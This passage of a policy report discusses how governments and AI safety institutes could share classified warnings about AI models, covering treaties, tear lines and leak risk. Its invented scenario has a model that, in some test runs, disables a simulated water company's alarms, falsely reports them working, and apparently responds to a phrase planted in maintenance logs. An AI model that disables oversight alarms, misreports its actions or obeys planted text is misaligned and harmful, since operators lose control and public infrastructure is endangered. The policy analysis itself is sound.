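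Above that level, governments cannot clear a long list of experts in case they are needed. Britain vets people for access to foreign secrets only when they have a confirmed need for it. An AI institute would therefore have to give its emergency analysts regular classified work, much as the nuclear laboratories do through their standing working groups.

Britain's agreement with Portugal (UK Government, 2025) states that neither side has to share anything. Its agreement with Hungary (UK Government, 2026) defines a third party as anyone, including a company, who is neither bound by the agreement nor working under a classified contract. Under similar wording elsewhere, an AI developer without such a contract would be a third party. Two governments could then discuss a secret report on the developer's model, but they would need the originator's consent to show the developer the report.

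The United States, Britain and the EU have agreements with each other covering classified information. The agreement between the United States and Britain dates from 1961, and the one between the United States and the EU from 2007. Britain and the EU signed theirs in December 2020. According to the European Commission, the EU shares classified information with outside countries only where such an agreement exists, and then case by case. The table shows which agreements the three have with five other countries where network members are based.

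| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Through NATO | General agreement | EU member, under EU rules |
| Japan | Military information | General agreement | Formal negotiations began in 2025 |
| South Korea | Military information | Military information | Agreement awaited |
| Singapore | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Kenya | None confirmed | None confirmed | None confirmed |

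An agreement may exist even where "None confirmed" is listed, since governments need not publish memoranda between defence ministries. But an official in Nairobi who wanted to join a classified discussion of AI could not count on such an agreement being in place.

The South Korean row shows a different gap. As its title indicates, the 2009 *Agreement between the UK and Korea on the protection of classified military information* covers military information. A civilian institute's test of a commercial model doesn't obviously qualify, so British and South Korean officials might have to route it through their defence ministries or negotiate a new agreement. The EU cannot yet offer another route because it has not concluded a classified-information agreement with South Korea. President Lee expressed hope at a summit in Brussels that one would be concluded quickly, Herald Business reported. At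 their 2025 summit, the EU and Japan welcomed the start of formal negotiations on a similar agreement.

Governments can write a narrow agreement when they cannot reach a broad one. In 2014 the American, Japanese and South Korean defence ministries arranged to share secrets about North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they relied on the protection requirements in existing American agreements with both countries. A similar arrangement for AI emergencies could be limited to named institutes and a defined subject.

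Agreements to share information need maintenance after they are signed, and political disputes can disrupt them. American and Japanese officials have discussed in detail whether their countries' vetting is equivalent, according to US Indo-Pacific Command. Japan and South Korea signed a military-information agreement in November 2016, but South Korea announced in August 2019 that it would not renew it, during a dispute in which each country removed the other from its list of trusted trade partners (MilitarySpot, *Disputes Between U.S. Allies Hinder Indo-Pacific Security*, 2019). South Korea suspended that decision in November 2019, just before the agreement would have lapsed.

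### An invented warning from Seoul

Suppose that at 8 p.m. one winter day, testers at South Korea's AI institute finish 50 runs with a new model made in California. Its task was to maintain the software of a simulated water company. In four runs it switched off the alarms that would have alerted operators to its changes, then reported that the alarms were working. Real water companies in Japan, Britain and Kenya use the same model. It is 11 a.m. in London, 6 a.m. in Washington and 3 a.m. at the developer's headquarters.

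The NSA has an intercepted conversation that might explain the behaviour, but the agency does not know about the tests in Seoul. It writes a report with a tear line and leaves its source out of the part below the line. The whole report might read as follows.

| Part of the report | Who may read it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Above the tear line | Secret: cleared American and British officials | Two officers of a foreign intelligence service wrote on their private chat server that a phrase planted in a maintenance log makes the model disable alarms and conceal this. They say they have used it against a Danish water company. This is the only source, and the NSA has not reproduced the effect. |
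| Below the tear line | Unclassified: AI institutes and water companies | Text planted in maintenance logs may make the model disable alarms and report that they are working. Someone may already have used this against a European water company. There is one source, and nobody has reproduced the effect. Companies should stop the model from changing alarm settings and test their alarms by hand today. |

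The lower version leaves out the chat server, the foreign service and the Danish company, so a reader cannot easily tell how the Americans got the information. It still includes the advice for a water company and the warning that there is only one source. Analysts failed to make that kind of warning clear when they relied on Curveball for claims about Iraq's mobile weapons plants. If an author removes such doubts along with the details of the source, readers will be more confident than the evidence allows.

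The lower-classification version is also useful to the testers in Seoul. They had filled their imitation company's logs with text from real ones, so they could check whether the four bad runs had any text in common. If the runs did, the testers could provide the confirmation that the NSA lacks. They would work faster with the exact phrase, but anyone who learned it could use it in an attack. A tear line works much better for protecting a source than for protecting a method that defenders need to know.

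Who would receive each piece of evidence depends on the channel.

| Channel | South Korean test logs | Developer's records | Text above the tear line | Text below the tear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network alone | All ten members, if Seoul sends them | CAISI and perhaps UK AISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody | All ten, if the NSA gives it to CAISI to pass on |
| Five Eyes alone | The five, if Seoul gives them to one and allows onward sharing | Whatever the developer lets the US government share | The US and UK; the other three if the NSA agrees | The five; Seoul only if one of them forwards it |
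| NATO alone | All 32, if Seoul sends them | Whatever the developer lets the US government share | The US and UK; the other 30 if the NSA releases it to NATO | All 32; Seoul only if one of them forwards it |
| Cleared group inside the network | All ten, if Seoul sends them | The group, if the developer agrees | American and British members; South Koreans if the NSA adds them | All ten, and the water companies |

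If the analysis went only through Five Eyes or NATO, the South Koreans might hand over their discovery and then be unable to read the explanation, because neither channel includes them. In the institute network alone, they could discuss the discovery freely but might never learn that an intercept existed.

A cleared group could connect the two. An American member who had read the full report would recognise the South Korean result and could ask the NSA to add South Korea to the report's release marking. The American agreement with South Korea would probably help, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and its intercept could count as military information. But the report might then go to South Korea's defence ministry, and the institute's testers would have to wait for the ministry to find them. The governments could avoid this by naming the testers in advance, clearing them, and agreeing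 in writing that the institute may receive such reports.

### Weak points of a cleared group

Delay would depend mostly on how many people have to consent. In the example, Seoul must agree to share its logs, the developer its records and the NSA its intercept. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing within six hours, and the three decide independently, the chance of having everything by then is

0.8³ = 51%

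If Seoul and the developer had agreed beforehand, the chance would be 80%. The figures are invented, but advance consent does improve the chance, and it has little downside for information that would be harmless to share. Developers will hesitate most over their internal records. They might agree more readily to a short list of questions that they would always answer, such as which customers use the model and whether the developer has seen the behaviour before.

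A cleared group would add some risk of leaks. Assuming, as before, a 1% chance per government per year, a group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Japan and South Korea would have about a 7% chance of a leak within a year, compared with 5% for the Five Eyes governments and 28% for NATO. In return for this small increase over the Five Eyes, the arrangement would give access to the team that found the problem and to Japan, where some of the affected companies are. Developers face a different risk, because a foreign official who learned about an unreleased model might help a rival company at home. Penalties for leaking state secrets may not cover that, so the group would need separate rules for commercial information.

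Leaving members out could damage the network. Singapore ran the main tests in two of the joint exercises, and its staff might reasonably resent being excluded after doing the difficult work. Kenya would receive instructions for its water companies but have no say in the analysis. An excluded institute might publish its own results early or withhold them, whether or not it meant to retaliate. One remedy would be a rule giving any institute that contributes evidence at least a releasable account of the group's conclusions within hours. Later publication, as the scientists proposed in October, would also let excluded institutes check whether the group had been right.

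The group would still depend on American consent, because the US government controls the intercept and its tear line and, as it showed in 2026, can cut off allies' access to a developer's models. Belfield thinks allies have some bargaining power because the chip industry depends on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies, but a threat to withhold chips would take months to have any effect and could badly damage an alliance.

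Allies can at least avoid becoming more dependent on Washington's decisions about what to release. Seoul owns the South Korean logs and can send them to anyone its agreement with the developer allows. If analysts combine the logs with the NSA's intercept in one report, originator control gives Washington a veto over sharing it. The group should therefore keep each country's findings in a separate document. Seoul could then warn Tokyo, London and Nairobi about the alarms that evening, while the Americans were still deciding what to release.
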